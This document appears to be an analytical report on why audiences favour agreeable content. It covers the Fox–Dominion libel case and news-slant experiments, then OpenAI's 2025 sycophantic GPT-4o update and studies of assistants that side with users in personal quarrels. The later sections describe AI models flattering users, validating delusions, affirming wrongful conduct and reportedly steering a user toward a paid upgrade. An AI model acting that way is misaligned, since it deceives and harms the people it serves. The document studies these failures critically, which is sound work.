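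In those weeks, guests and hosts on Fox said that Dominion Voting Systems, whose machines were used in 28 states, had helped steal the election. Dominion sued, citing twenty broadcasts and four claims: that it had rigged the vote, that an algorithm in its machines had changed the totals, that it had ties to rigged elections in Venezuela, and that it had paid kickbacks to officials.

The Dominion suit settled whether the statements at issue were false, a question most studies of agreeable content leave open. In *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023), Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court ruled on the evidence before any trial. WHYY's *Delaware judge* quotes his finding that it was "CRYSTAL clear" that none of the statements about Dominion were true. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he planned to tell jurors the statements were false, so they would not have to decide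 that themselves. Axios' *Dominion gets ruling to take Fox News to trial* (2023) reports that he also barred Fox from arguing that it had neutrally reported other people's allegations or had only expressed opinions.

The claims about Dominion therefore went beyond Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which outlets slant the news only by omitting facts. But computer scientists, hackers and members of Congress had worried for years about the security of voting machines, and Dominion's own emails later revealed technical faults. Fox did not know of these faults at the time, and the court described them as unrelated to the claims in the suit.

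### What the messages show about motive

Dominion obtained thousands of internal Fox messages, many of them about the network's audience. Two days after the election, the host Tucker Carlson warned a producer that Newsmax could seriously damage Fox if Trump backed it. A week later, a Fox reporter publicly corrected a Trump tweet about Dominion, and Carlson told two fellow hosts that she should be fired because she was hurting the company and the share price was down. In December, after another Fox journalist fact-checked the fraud claims on air, the chief executive, Suzanne Scott, complained that this was bad for business and that viewers were angry.

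Some of the same people did not believe what guests were saying on their network. In mid-November, Carlson told a colleague that Sidney Powell, a lawyer promoting the Dominion story, was lying. The next day he told viewers that Powell had produced no evidence when asked for it, and Trump's supporters responded angrily. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, acknowledged under oath that some hosts had endorsed the stolen-election story and that he could have kept Powell off the air.

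Executives could have intervened. The court noted that Scott could tell programmes not to invite particular guests, and that staff had asked for permission to book Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer. Another executive, Meade Cooper, had rejected in an email the idea that hosts had no bosses exercising judgment. Fox also knew before the election that many people would vote by post. Its projections team had written that key states would look Republican at first and then shift as officials counted postal ballots, and that the shift would not mean anything was wrong with the count.

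These messages are strong evidence that people in charge at Fox worried about losing viewers and saw accurate reporting as a cause. The theory of like-minded readers predicts this when a rival offers more agreeable news. The messages are weaker evidence about the viewers' motives. Someone who thought the Arizona projection was mistaken or dishonest could have switched to Newsmax in search of a more accurate channel, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, and ratings do not record why viewers left. The messages also do not establish whether the false broadcasts won viewers back or how much money those broadcasts brought in.

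Advertisers were also a source of commercial pressure. The court listed Mike Lindell, a prominent promoter of the fraud claims, among the people relevant to the case, and noted that his company, MyPillow, was one of Fox's biggest sponsors. An outlet may want to please both an advertiser and its audience, and the two motives are hard to separate when the advertiser and audience believe the same thing.

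The court did not decide whether Fox knew the claims about Dominion were false. Under US libel law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Fortune (2023) reported that neither side had persuaded the judge on this point, so a jury would have to decide it. Fox maintained that the First Amendment protected its coverage and that Dominion had neither shown malice nor suffered damage. On 18 April 2023, as the trial was about to begin, Fox settled for $787.5 million, about half of the $1.6 billion Dominion had claimed. Fox acknowledged the court's rulings that certain claims about Dominion were false.

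Newsmax, which had gained from Fox's trouble, also settled with Smartmatic, another voting technology company, for 40 million dollars in 2024 and with Dominion for 67 million in August 2025. Smartmatic had also sued Fox for 2.7 billion dollars in 2021.

In the model, χ is the reader's dislike of slant, but Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that the results would be the same if the outlet bore the cost of slanting instead. Libel law imposes such a cost, and in these cases it was large. But libel law applies only when a falsehood harms someone who can sue. Dominion could sue because the claims named it, but if a channel tells viewers the economy is better than it is, there is no obvious plaintiff.

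### Separating a taste for agreement from trust

*The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) tested why people prefer like-minded news by changing their beliefs about one newspaper and then measuring whether they wanted to read it. The researchers split about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020 between two experiments. In the first, about 2,700 voters learned of an official estimate of the effects of a $15 minimum wage. The estimate included a figure Democrats would like (900,000 people lifted out of poverty) and one Republicans would like (1.4 million jobs lost).

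The *Boston Herald*, a small newspaper that few participants knew well, had published two articles on the subject. One gave both figures and the other gave only the job losses. Each participant heard about one of the two articles and could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the paper's stories. The second experiment tested a left-wing slant in the same way with the remaining voters, using two *Herald* articles about a Republican health care plan. One of them said how many people would lose insurance but not that the plan would reduce the deficit.

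A one-sided article should put off everyone if people care only about accuracy, but attract the side it favours if they care only about agreement.

| Voters | Slant | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups when balanced | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right-wing | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
| Biden | Left-wing | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 (not significant) |
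| Trump | Left-wing | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |
| Trump | Right-wing | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 (not significant) |

The results for Biden voters separate trust from taste more clearly. Biden voters thought the newsletter was much less accurate when it leaned either way, but they turned away in large numbers only when it leaned against them. Distrust alone doesn't explain that difference. Trump voters thought the newsletter was only slightly less accurate when it leaned right, so their continued interest in it could reflect trust as easily as taste. Their reaction to the left-wing slant is also less certain, because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for their other characteristics.

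Chopra and colleagues used these results to estimate that people give 41 per cent of the weight to the accuracy motive and 59 per cent to the agreement motive, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out equal weights. In an exploratory comparison, Biden voters without a college degree cared almost entirely about agreement, while those with a degree cared about both.

The slant did not significantly increase sign-ups in any group. A newspaper that gave up balanced reporting would have lost readers on the other side without clearly gaining any on its own. This is evidence against the idea that slant by itself attracts readers, although a newspaper whose readers all lean one way would risk losing few of them by slanting its coverage toward their views.

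The design may understate the demand for slanted news, because participants saw the figure that the newspaper had left out, whereas readers in ordinary life seldom learn what is missing. On the other hand, signing up was a small commitment, because the newsletter was free and meant only one email a week. A separate check with *The New York Times* suggests that signing up was still meaningful. People who signed up for a similar newsletter were willing to pay about 26 per cent more for a subscription than those who did not.

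### When readers can choose how their news is written

Readers usually have to take an outlet's choice of stories, its tone and its politics together. Generative AI makes it easy to separate them. For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a news app, TailorMadeTimes, that used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to prepare several versions of each Associated Press article. Readers could use sliders to switch all the articles to versions that were more entertaining, more positive, more negative or simpler. Some users could also choose a liberal or a conservative version. Others had a "Facts Only" option instead, which the app described as less opinionated and focused on the facts.

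The political versions changed the emphasis and vocabulary, so a conservative version would call the estate tax a "death tax", for example. But the rewriting system had instructions not to invent or omit facts, and an automated check of about 59,000 versions found that they kept more than 96 per cent of the core facts. This tested demand for agreeable framing, with very little falsehood involved, and the versions were clearly labelled for users.

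People wanted the feature. In a preliminary experiment with 5,005 participants, mentioning it raised downloads by around 40 per cent, whether it offered political versions or removed opinion. In the main experiment, participants earned a reward for using the app for 10 days. Those who could choose political versions spent 37 per cent of their time in the default, regular version. Democrats spent 24 per cent of their time in the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25 per cent in the conservative one. When Facts Only replaced the political versions, users spent 46 per cent of their time in it and 18 per cent in the default. The pattern held for both parties and continued after the rewards stopped.

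About a quarter of reading time indicates a sizeable demand for agreement, given that these users had to ask for it openly, though most people spent most of their time elsewhere. No user had both options, so the experiment does not show how many would choose facts over a flattering version. The name "Facts Only" is also attractive in itself, and few people think of their own side's account as opinion. Chopra and colleagues cite research finding that audiences regard opinion programmes as highly informative, especially programmes they agree with. A loyal viewer of such a programme might therefore sincerely ask for facts and expect the kind of account the programme gives.

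Each person in a control group received one version at random, without a label. After the rewards stopped, these users spent about the same amount of time on the app whichever version they had, including the negative one, which people with sliders almost never chose. But the control group was less satisfied than the users who could customise, mainly because of those given negative or politically slanted news. A company that tracked only time spent would have missed this difference. Within the control group, people who had complained beforehand that news was too opinionated did use the app more if they got Facts Only.

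Customisation made people more satisfied with their news but had no measurable effect on political polarisation or on what they knew. This is unsurprising, since everyone read about the same events. The result might have been different if the app had let them choose the events. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, some people who were comfortable with personalised news said they liked it because it skipped subjects that bored them or that they deliberately avoided. A smaller number trusted algorithms to be less biased than human editors. These people might not notice if a personalised service began to favour their views.

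### How AI summaries could make outlets more partisan

AI can also affect slant by taking readers away from news outlets. In a 2026 survey, only 10 per cent of people worldwide used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ask how outlets would respond if many more readers could get a free, balanced summary from an AI system.

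Readers in the model want information because it helps them make decisions, and none of them prefers news that confirms their views. Each outlet divides a limited capacity to inform between information that everyone values, such as whether a product is safe, and information that matters mainly to its own kind of reader, such as whether the product suits a particular lifestyle. Outlets include information that everyone values partly to attract readers whose interests they don't closely match. The model also includes an AI summary, which is either right or worthless. Readers know how often it is right but cannot tell which summaries to trust.

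When the readers of two outlets care equally about the two kinds of information, an AI that is right less than 15 per cent of the time changes nothing. Between 15 and 42 per cent, nobody switches to the AI, but the outlets have to cut prices for their most loyal readers, who had been paying the most. Above 42 per cent, the AI starts to take the readers who are furthest from either outlet, and the outlets then have less reason to provide information of general interest. When the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, the outlets keep about half of their readers, and the share of their capacity that goes to generally useful information drops from 71 to 56 per cent.

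Liu and Zhu use "polarisation" to mean this greater specialisation. It differs from slant because the outlets in the model never mislead anyone. The effect is weaker when there are more outlets. If readers put more weight on generally useful information, the AI has to be more reliable before the effect begins. The effect can begin sooner if the AI depends on the outlets for its material, because an outlet then has a further reason to hold back generally useful information: printing it would improve the AI, which is a competitor.

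The evidence so far supports the first half of this account better than the second. Liu and Zhu cite figures from Piano, a company that supplies software to publishers, showing that search traffic to hundreds of news sites fell by 36 per cent in 2025 while their total audience fell by only 9 per cent. The remaining search visitors each brought in 31 per cent more revenue from new subscriptions on average, as one would expect if casual readers had left first. Publishers say they are responding with members' newsletters, podcasts and personalised content for their remaining subscribers. These could carry more partisan news, but they could just as well carry better reporting for people willing to pay for it.

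## GPT-4o: how ratings and return visits favoured a flattering model

Editors have to guess which stories will please readers, but a company that runs an AI assistant can ask users to rate individual answers, then train the assistant to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that relied more on such ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they had liked it.

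### How ratings shape answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains these updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, and a training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

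Suppose the user with the market stall has a bad plan. In this invented example, the main reward signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 4 and 9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer's total is 8 − 4w and the flattering answer's is 5 + 4w. Training favours the candid answer only when w is below 0.375. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 6.8 to 6.2. At 0.45, it trails by 6.2 to 6.8, so a modest change in weights can reverse which answer the training encourages.

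The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example, three changes that each added 0.15 to w would seem harmless individually or in pairs, but all three together would tip the balance towards flattery.

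Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

A thumbs-down is useful in training because it usually means something was wrong with the answer, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. A user who is told that her plan to rent a stall is sound rates the answer before she rents it, so her rating can reflect her pleasure at the answer but not the money she later loses. The rating also doesn't show whether she liked the warmth or the verdict. A model trained on many such ratings could therefore learn to be kind, to agree or to mislead, depending on which happened to go with approval.

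### From a good trial to a withdrawal

OpenAI checked each update in four ways before release. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and expert staff talked to the model. Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

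The April update did well in the automated tests and the A/B test. None of the checks before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

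In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a fuller account, saying that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Neither account measures how often the model told users something false.

### The version called HH

The fullest outside account is *The New York Times*'s investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Staff came to call the standout version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back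 to it daily.

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI began tracking return rates in early 2023. He said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used a product. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

This is compatible with OpenAI's own account, which mentions "usage patterns" among the results of its A/B tests but gives no details. The two accounts differ more on what staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. That may not count as a formal warning, but it suggests that some staff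 had correctly identified the fault before the launch, and that the good trial results outweighed their concern.

The trial can't establish that users came back because HH flattered them, since HH differed from the previous version in many ways. Engineers had also been trying to improve its science, coding, intuition and memory, any of which could have brought people back. OpenAI's later inquiry found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. That explains why HH was flattering, but not how much of its advantage in return visits came from flattery. A better test would have compared two versions that differed only in how readily they agreed with users. Neither account gives the size of the advantage or the length of the trial.

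If users enjoyed HH, it is puzzling that complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, while the average user was as pleased as people in the trial had been. Widely shared examples may also have changed how people took the praise. People in the trial had little reason to doubt the model when it called their ideas brilliant, but people who had just seen it praise a soggy cereal cafe did. In the terms used earlier, publicity may have turned naive users into sophisticated ones, who place little value on false praise. OpenAI said it had monitored usage over that weekend, but it published no figures that would settle the question.

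The rollback did not remove all the flattery either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. A firm that sells one model for everything can find it hard to remove a bad trait without losing useful ones that arrived with it.

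ChatGPT told some people things that spring and summer that were plainly false. It assured an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that could break the internet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that some users were seriously harmed, but not how common such harm was or whether the falsehoods made the average user more loyal.

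### What the lawsuits add

Several states have since argued in court that OpenAI profits when ChatGPT agrees with its users. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of designing ChatGPT to affirm what users tell it so that they talk for longer, supply more training data and buy more expensive subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, the recruiter in Toronto. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that he would need the paid version to work out his theory properly, and he upgraded immediately.

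If that account is right, it links a comforting falsehood to a payment unusually directly, because Brooks's belief in the claim gave him a reason to buy. The complaint cites an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. But this is one man's experience, which the complaint takes from a magazine article, and it doesn't show that OpenAI intended the sale to happen that way. The state's argument about profit relies on press reports and published research, so it adds nothing to what the *Times* reported about HH.

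The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often yes was the right answer, since many people ask an assistant to confirm something they already have right.

In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and would keep adding safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, are suing separately. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described their case as bringing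 chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Such cases could bring out internal records that show how much the return rates counted in April 2025.

### What one point of retention is worth

Small changes in retention matter a lot to a company that charges by the month. Suppose a subscription costs 20 dollars a month and 90 per cent of subscribers renew each month. An average new subscriber brings in 20 dollars in the first month, 18 in the second, 16.20 in the third and so on, for a total of 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 200 dollars. At 91 per cent, the total is 20 ÷ 0.09, or about 222 dollars, so one more percentage point of retention raises revenue per subscriber by 11 per cent.

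| Monthly retention | Average months paid | Revenue per subscriber | Revenue with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | $100 | $105 |
| 90% | 10 | $200 | $222 |
| 95% | 20 | $400 | $500 |

An extra percentage point in the renewal rate is worth more to a company whose rate is already high. These figures overstate the gain because they leave out the cost of running the model and treat a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. Even so, a version that slightly increased renewals could easily be worth more than one that answered a few more questions correctly.

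HH reportedly improved daily return, which is not the same as renewal. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, and a subscriber who starts opening it every day instead of every other day might have renewed anyway. A company can measure daily return in a short trial, but it has to hope that this predicts renewals, which earn it money.

That hope can fail. Suppose a flattering version raises the first renewal from 90 to 95 per cent, but some users then tire of the praise or lose money on bad advice, and only 88 per cent renew each month after that. A one-month trial would favour the flattering version by five points, yet each subscriber would bring in about 178 dollars instead of 200. But if users never discover that they have been misled, renewals may not fall later, and a longer trial would favour flattery too. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised after the rollback,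 would correct only the first kind of mistake.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business contracts

Under a flat subscription, a longer conversation earns OpenAI nothing extra and uses more computing. The company earns money when subscribers renew or move to a higher plan, and some higher plans include more conversation. In September 2026, Plus subscribers could use OpenAI's main voice model for up to three hours a day, against 15 hours on a 100-dollar Pro plan and unlimited use on a 200-dollar one. A person who wants to talk to ChatGPT all day therefore has a reason to upgrade, which makes Florida's allegation about costlier subscriptions plausible as a description of the incentive, whatever the company intended.

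Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to value visits from people who will never subscribe, because each return visit is another chance to show an advertisement. According to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *OpenAI广告业务上线约200天 年化营收规模突破10亿美元* (2026), OpenAI announced on 31 August 2026 that its annualised advertising revenue had passed 1 billion dollars, about 200 days after the advertising business launched.

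A billion dollars a year equals the revenue from about 4.2 million subscriptions at 20 dollars a month. Spread over the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it is 1.25 dollars each. A retained subscriber is worth far more than a retained viewer of advertisements, but there are many more viewers to retain. Advertising can't explain the launch of HH, because OpenAI didn't start selling advertisements until about ten months later, but it could now strengthen the same pull towards flattery. Advertisers may also care more about whether the assistant praises their products than whether it flatters the user.

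Business contracts should weaken the pull towards flattery, because the person paying for the assistant is often not the one being flattered. An employer that buys an assistant to write software can check whether the software works. But a manager may decide whether to renew by asking staff how much they like the assistant, and some work, such as a strategy paper, is hard to check.

Business customers also want continuity. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations that depend on an earlier model can switch on older ones for a limited transition period. An office may have spent months testing its instructions on a particular model, and an unexpected improvement can disrupt its work. So a customer who asks for an old model back doesn't necessarily want flattery.

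### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI unintentionally tested that demand in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, a less validating model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, while *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dates Altman's announcement of the reversal to a few days after the launch. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for users with paid plans, and Altman said the company would watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it.

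On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The model remained available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

The figure of 0.1 per cent appears to count all users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o because they were not paying, so it probably understates demand among those who could. Dividing it by the fraction of daily users who had access gives the share of them who chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share would be 1 per cent if one in ten had access, 2 per cent if one in twenty did, and 5 per cent if one in fifty did. The notice does not give the fraction, so the true share can't be calculated, but it is at least 0.1 per cent.

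Paying customers probably use ChatGPT more often than others, so they make up more of the daily users than of all users, which keeps the estimated share from being very high. But someone who used GPT-4o one day a week would be counted only on that day, so the number of weekly users could be several times the daily number. Users also had to pick GPT-4o from a menu instead of accepting the newer model, which probably discouraged people with only a mild preference.

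The number of people is uncertain too. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated about 100,000 from a figure of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number larger. If the 0.1 per cent referred to all 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000.

At 20 dollars a month, between 100,000 and 800,000 subscribers would bring in 24 to 192 million dollars a year. OpenAI would have lost that much only if all of them had cancelled, though some were on more expensive plans. The loss would have been noticeable but small next to the new advertising business, and the company may have expected most of them to stay. OpenAI was willing to retire the model, which suggests it didn't think the attachment was worth much in revenue.

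None of these figures measures willingness to pay for GPT-4o itself. Subscribers were buying access to every model on their plan, and someone who already subscribed for other reasons paid nothing extra to use GPT-4o. The notice doesn't include what would be the most informative numbers: how many people subscribed in August 2025 to get GPT-4o back, and how many cancelled in February 2026 when OpenAI withdrew it.

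### Falsehood, warmth, continuity or a familiar tool

According to OpenAI, the Plus and Pro subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back said they needed more time to move important work, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. They also preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Neither reason is a request for falsehood. But a company has little reason to report that its customers wanted to be misled, and customers who believed the model's praise would not call it false.

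Other users described a relationship with the model. One wrote on X that every model could declare its love but that only GPT-4o "made me feel it", adding, "He understood." The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* describes Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who first used ChatGPT in July 2025 to identify flowers. He was soon discussing childhood traumas with it, and then the model changed without warning. Someone in his position might have been just as upset if a blunt confidant had suddenly turned sweet. Schmidt's loss was partly one of continuity, and it is impossible to tell from complaints made after a sudden change how much users missed continuity and how much they missed being agreed with.

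OpenAI tried to satisfy the demand for warmth without bringing back GPT-4o's faults. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. By January 2026 the vast majority of usage had shifted to GPT-5.2. This shift is consistent with most people having wanted warmth, but also with most people using whatever model appears first.

A friendlier setting was not enough for the remaining users, and some tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o through the API. The time and money this required are better evidence of strong demand than a rating or a post on X, although only a few people went this far. But GPT-5.2 differed from GPT-4o in more than tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of relationship that GPT-4o's admirers had formed. Those who left the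 new model may have missed false praise, or they may have missed a conversation partner that didn't repeatedly suggest they seek company elsewhere.

People who chose GPT-4o had to select it by name, and the April update had already made its flattery notorious. Knowing about the flattery removes most of the value of false praise, but not of warmth or familiarity. Their choice therefore suggests that they wanted warmth and continuity more than falsehood. Falsehood could still have been part of the appeal, because people can know that a model tends to flatter and still believe it was sincere with them.

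### What OpenAI changed, and what it measures now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. If this rule had been in force in April, the staff who thought HH felt wrong would have had a formal basis for stopping it. OpenAI also said it would invite volunteers to try some updates early and add tests for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

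Adler warned in an interview with *Fortune* that training might not solve the problem entirely, because a model trained not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid only obvious sycophancy (Goldman, 2025). That would be worse for users, who can more easily recognise and discount clumsy flattery. The section on redesigning assistants discusses which changes do reduce sycophancy.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do, and that a shorter visit is often a sign that the product worked. The company added reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it had changed how it used feedback. But it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful, and it expected people ChatGPT helped to subscribe "for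 the long haul".

Rejecting time spent as a goal removes one reason to prolong conversations. It does less about the problem in April, because HH had reportedly done well on return visits, and people return to a pleasant tool as well as a useful one. Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely or troubled people may use it more.

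GPT-5, released the same month, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

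The Code Orange is good evidence that managers believed a less validating model was costing them users while competitors were gaining. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because GPT-5 changed many things besides its readiness to agree, and rivals had improved their own products. The memo, as the *Times* described it, did not ask for more flattery. Employees could have met its target of 5 per cent more daily users in less than three months with a faster app or better search. But warmth was an obvious thing to try, since users were asking for it, and by the end of November OpenAI was offering a choice of personalities that included "friendly" and "candid". In its retirement notice in January 2026, OpenAI promised further work on personality and on answers that users found preachy or too cautious.

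Later updates tried to improve both accuracy and personal appeal. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the standard model in May 2026, made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also drew more on a user's past chats, files and, if connected, email. The drop in false claims is a real gain, and it shows that a more appealing assistant need not be less accurate. But the figure doesn't measure whether the model was also less likely to praise a weak plan, which may contain no factual errors. The greater use of memory matters because, after the April update, OpenAI had linked memory to sycophancy in some cases.

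OpenAI has publicly stated its aims, but not its current retention, how much weight it gives retention when choosing between versions, or whether more agreeable versions still do better. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) points out that the company's plan to go public adds to the pressure to earn money from advertising. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information on advertising, sycophancy and how it keeps people using ChatGPT, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The subpoena is part of an inquiry by 42 state attorneys general, and Tom's Hardware (2026) describes it as a way to gather information rather than an accusation.

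## Advice on personal conflicts: people preferred the assistant that agreed

OpenAI's A/B test of HH could not show whether users came back for the flattery, because HH differed from the earlier model in many other ways. Several research teams have since run experiments with assistants that differ mainly in how readily they agree. Most concern quarrels with friends, partners and relatives, where agreement is pleasant and nobody can look up who was right.

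### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They gave each model about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared its answers with human answers, mostly top-rated replies on Reddit. GPT-4o sorted the answers into clear approval, clear disapproval and everything else. The main measure was the share of clear verdicts that were approvals.

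The paper's summary reports that the models approved "49% more often" than people, and press accounts interpret this figure differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a model is 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the paper's chart as showing gaps in percentage points.

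The second reading is correct. The human approval rate was 39 per cent, so a rate 49 per cent higher would be only 58 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists rates from 77 to 94 per cent for the individual models. Their average is 87 per cent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The headline figure of 49 may be an average of the figures for the paper's three sets of questions, which were 48, 51 and 47.

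The size of the gap depends on how answers are counted, because most answers from both people and models contained no clear verdict. People clearly approved in 12 per cent of all their answers and the average model in about 25 per cent, though two of the 11 models approved about as often as people or less. The gap in disapproval was larger, with people clearly disapproving in 19 per cent of their answers and the models in about 3 per cent. Part of this may reflect Reddit, where strangers vote for the replies they like and the person asking has no special say.

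The second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch after finding no bins in a park, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. Since every post had the same verdict, a model that answered at random would have sided with about half the posters. The 51 per cent figure therefore shows that models often disagree with Reddit, but it doesn't show that they do so to please the user.

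The third set contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful conduct, such as lying about when documents were sent. The models differed much more on this set, with approval ranging from 22 to 71 per cent of their clear verdicts.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Some users found GPT-5, one of them, colder than GPT-4o, but both approved in 91 per cent of their clear verdicts on the advice questions, so a cooler tone evidently does not mean less agreement.

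### What agreement did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In one post, a 15-year-old tells her mother at a birthday dinner that by "mom" she had meant her aunt, "the one who actually raised me".

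In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own in a live chat with GPT-4o. Half of them talked to a version instructed to treat their conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the rest to a version instructed to treat it as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathetic.

The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing reply compared with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

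| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
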